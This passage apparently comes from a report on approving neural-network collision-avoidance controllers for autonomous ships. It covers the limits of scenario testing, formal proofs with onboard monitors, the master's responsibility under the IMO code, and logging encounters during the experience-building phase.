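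Scenario search is most useful for finding reasons to withhold approval, since an inspector can rerun a counterexample without understanding the controller's neural network. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence for approval. To show with 95 percent confidence that a controller fails in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, a developer would need about 30,000 independent, randomly drawn encounters without a failure. At the rate of 49 critical encounters a month that Krasowski and Althoff found in AIS data, that would take about 50 years, so most of the testing has to happen in simulation. The result then depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is, and nobody has yet shown that models such as the Intelligent Sailing Model reproduce the behavior of real crews.

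A proof like Krasowski and Althoff's avoids the sampling problem, but the authority would have to decide whether its assumptions hold at sea. An onboard monitor could help by recording when another ship moves outside its predicted region or when the sensors are less accurate than the proof assumes.

Approval also raises the question of who is responsible for a maneuver. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board. A master in a control center on land would need to know which rule the ship broke and whether it had a better option. An audit like the one for posetal games could provide this information, which is not available from a neural network alone.

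The experience-building phase would be a good time to collect such records. If every participating ship logged its encounters and scored them with the same formulas, authorities could compare controllers with each other and with crewed ships in the same waters. Developers and authorities would have to agree early in the phase on the formulas and the data to record, because work on the binding code begins in 2028.
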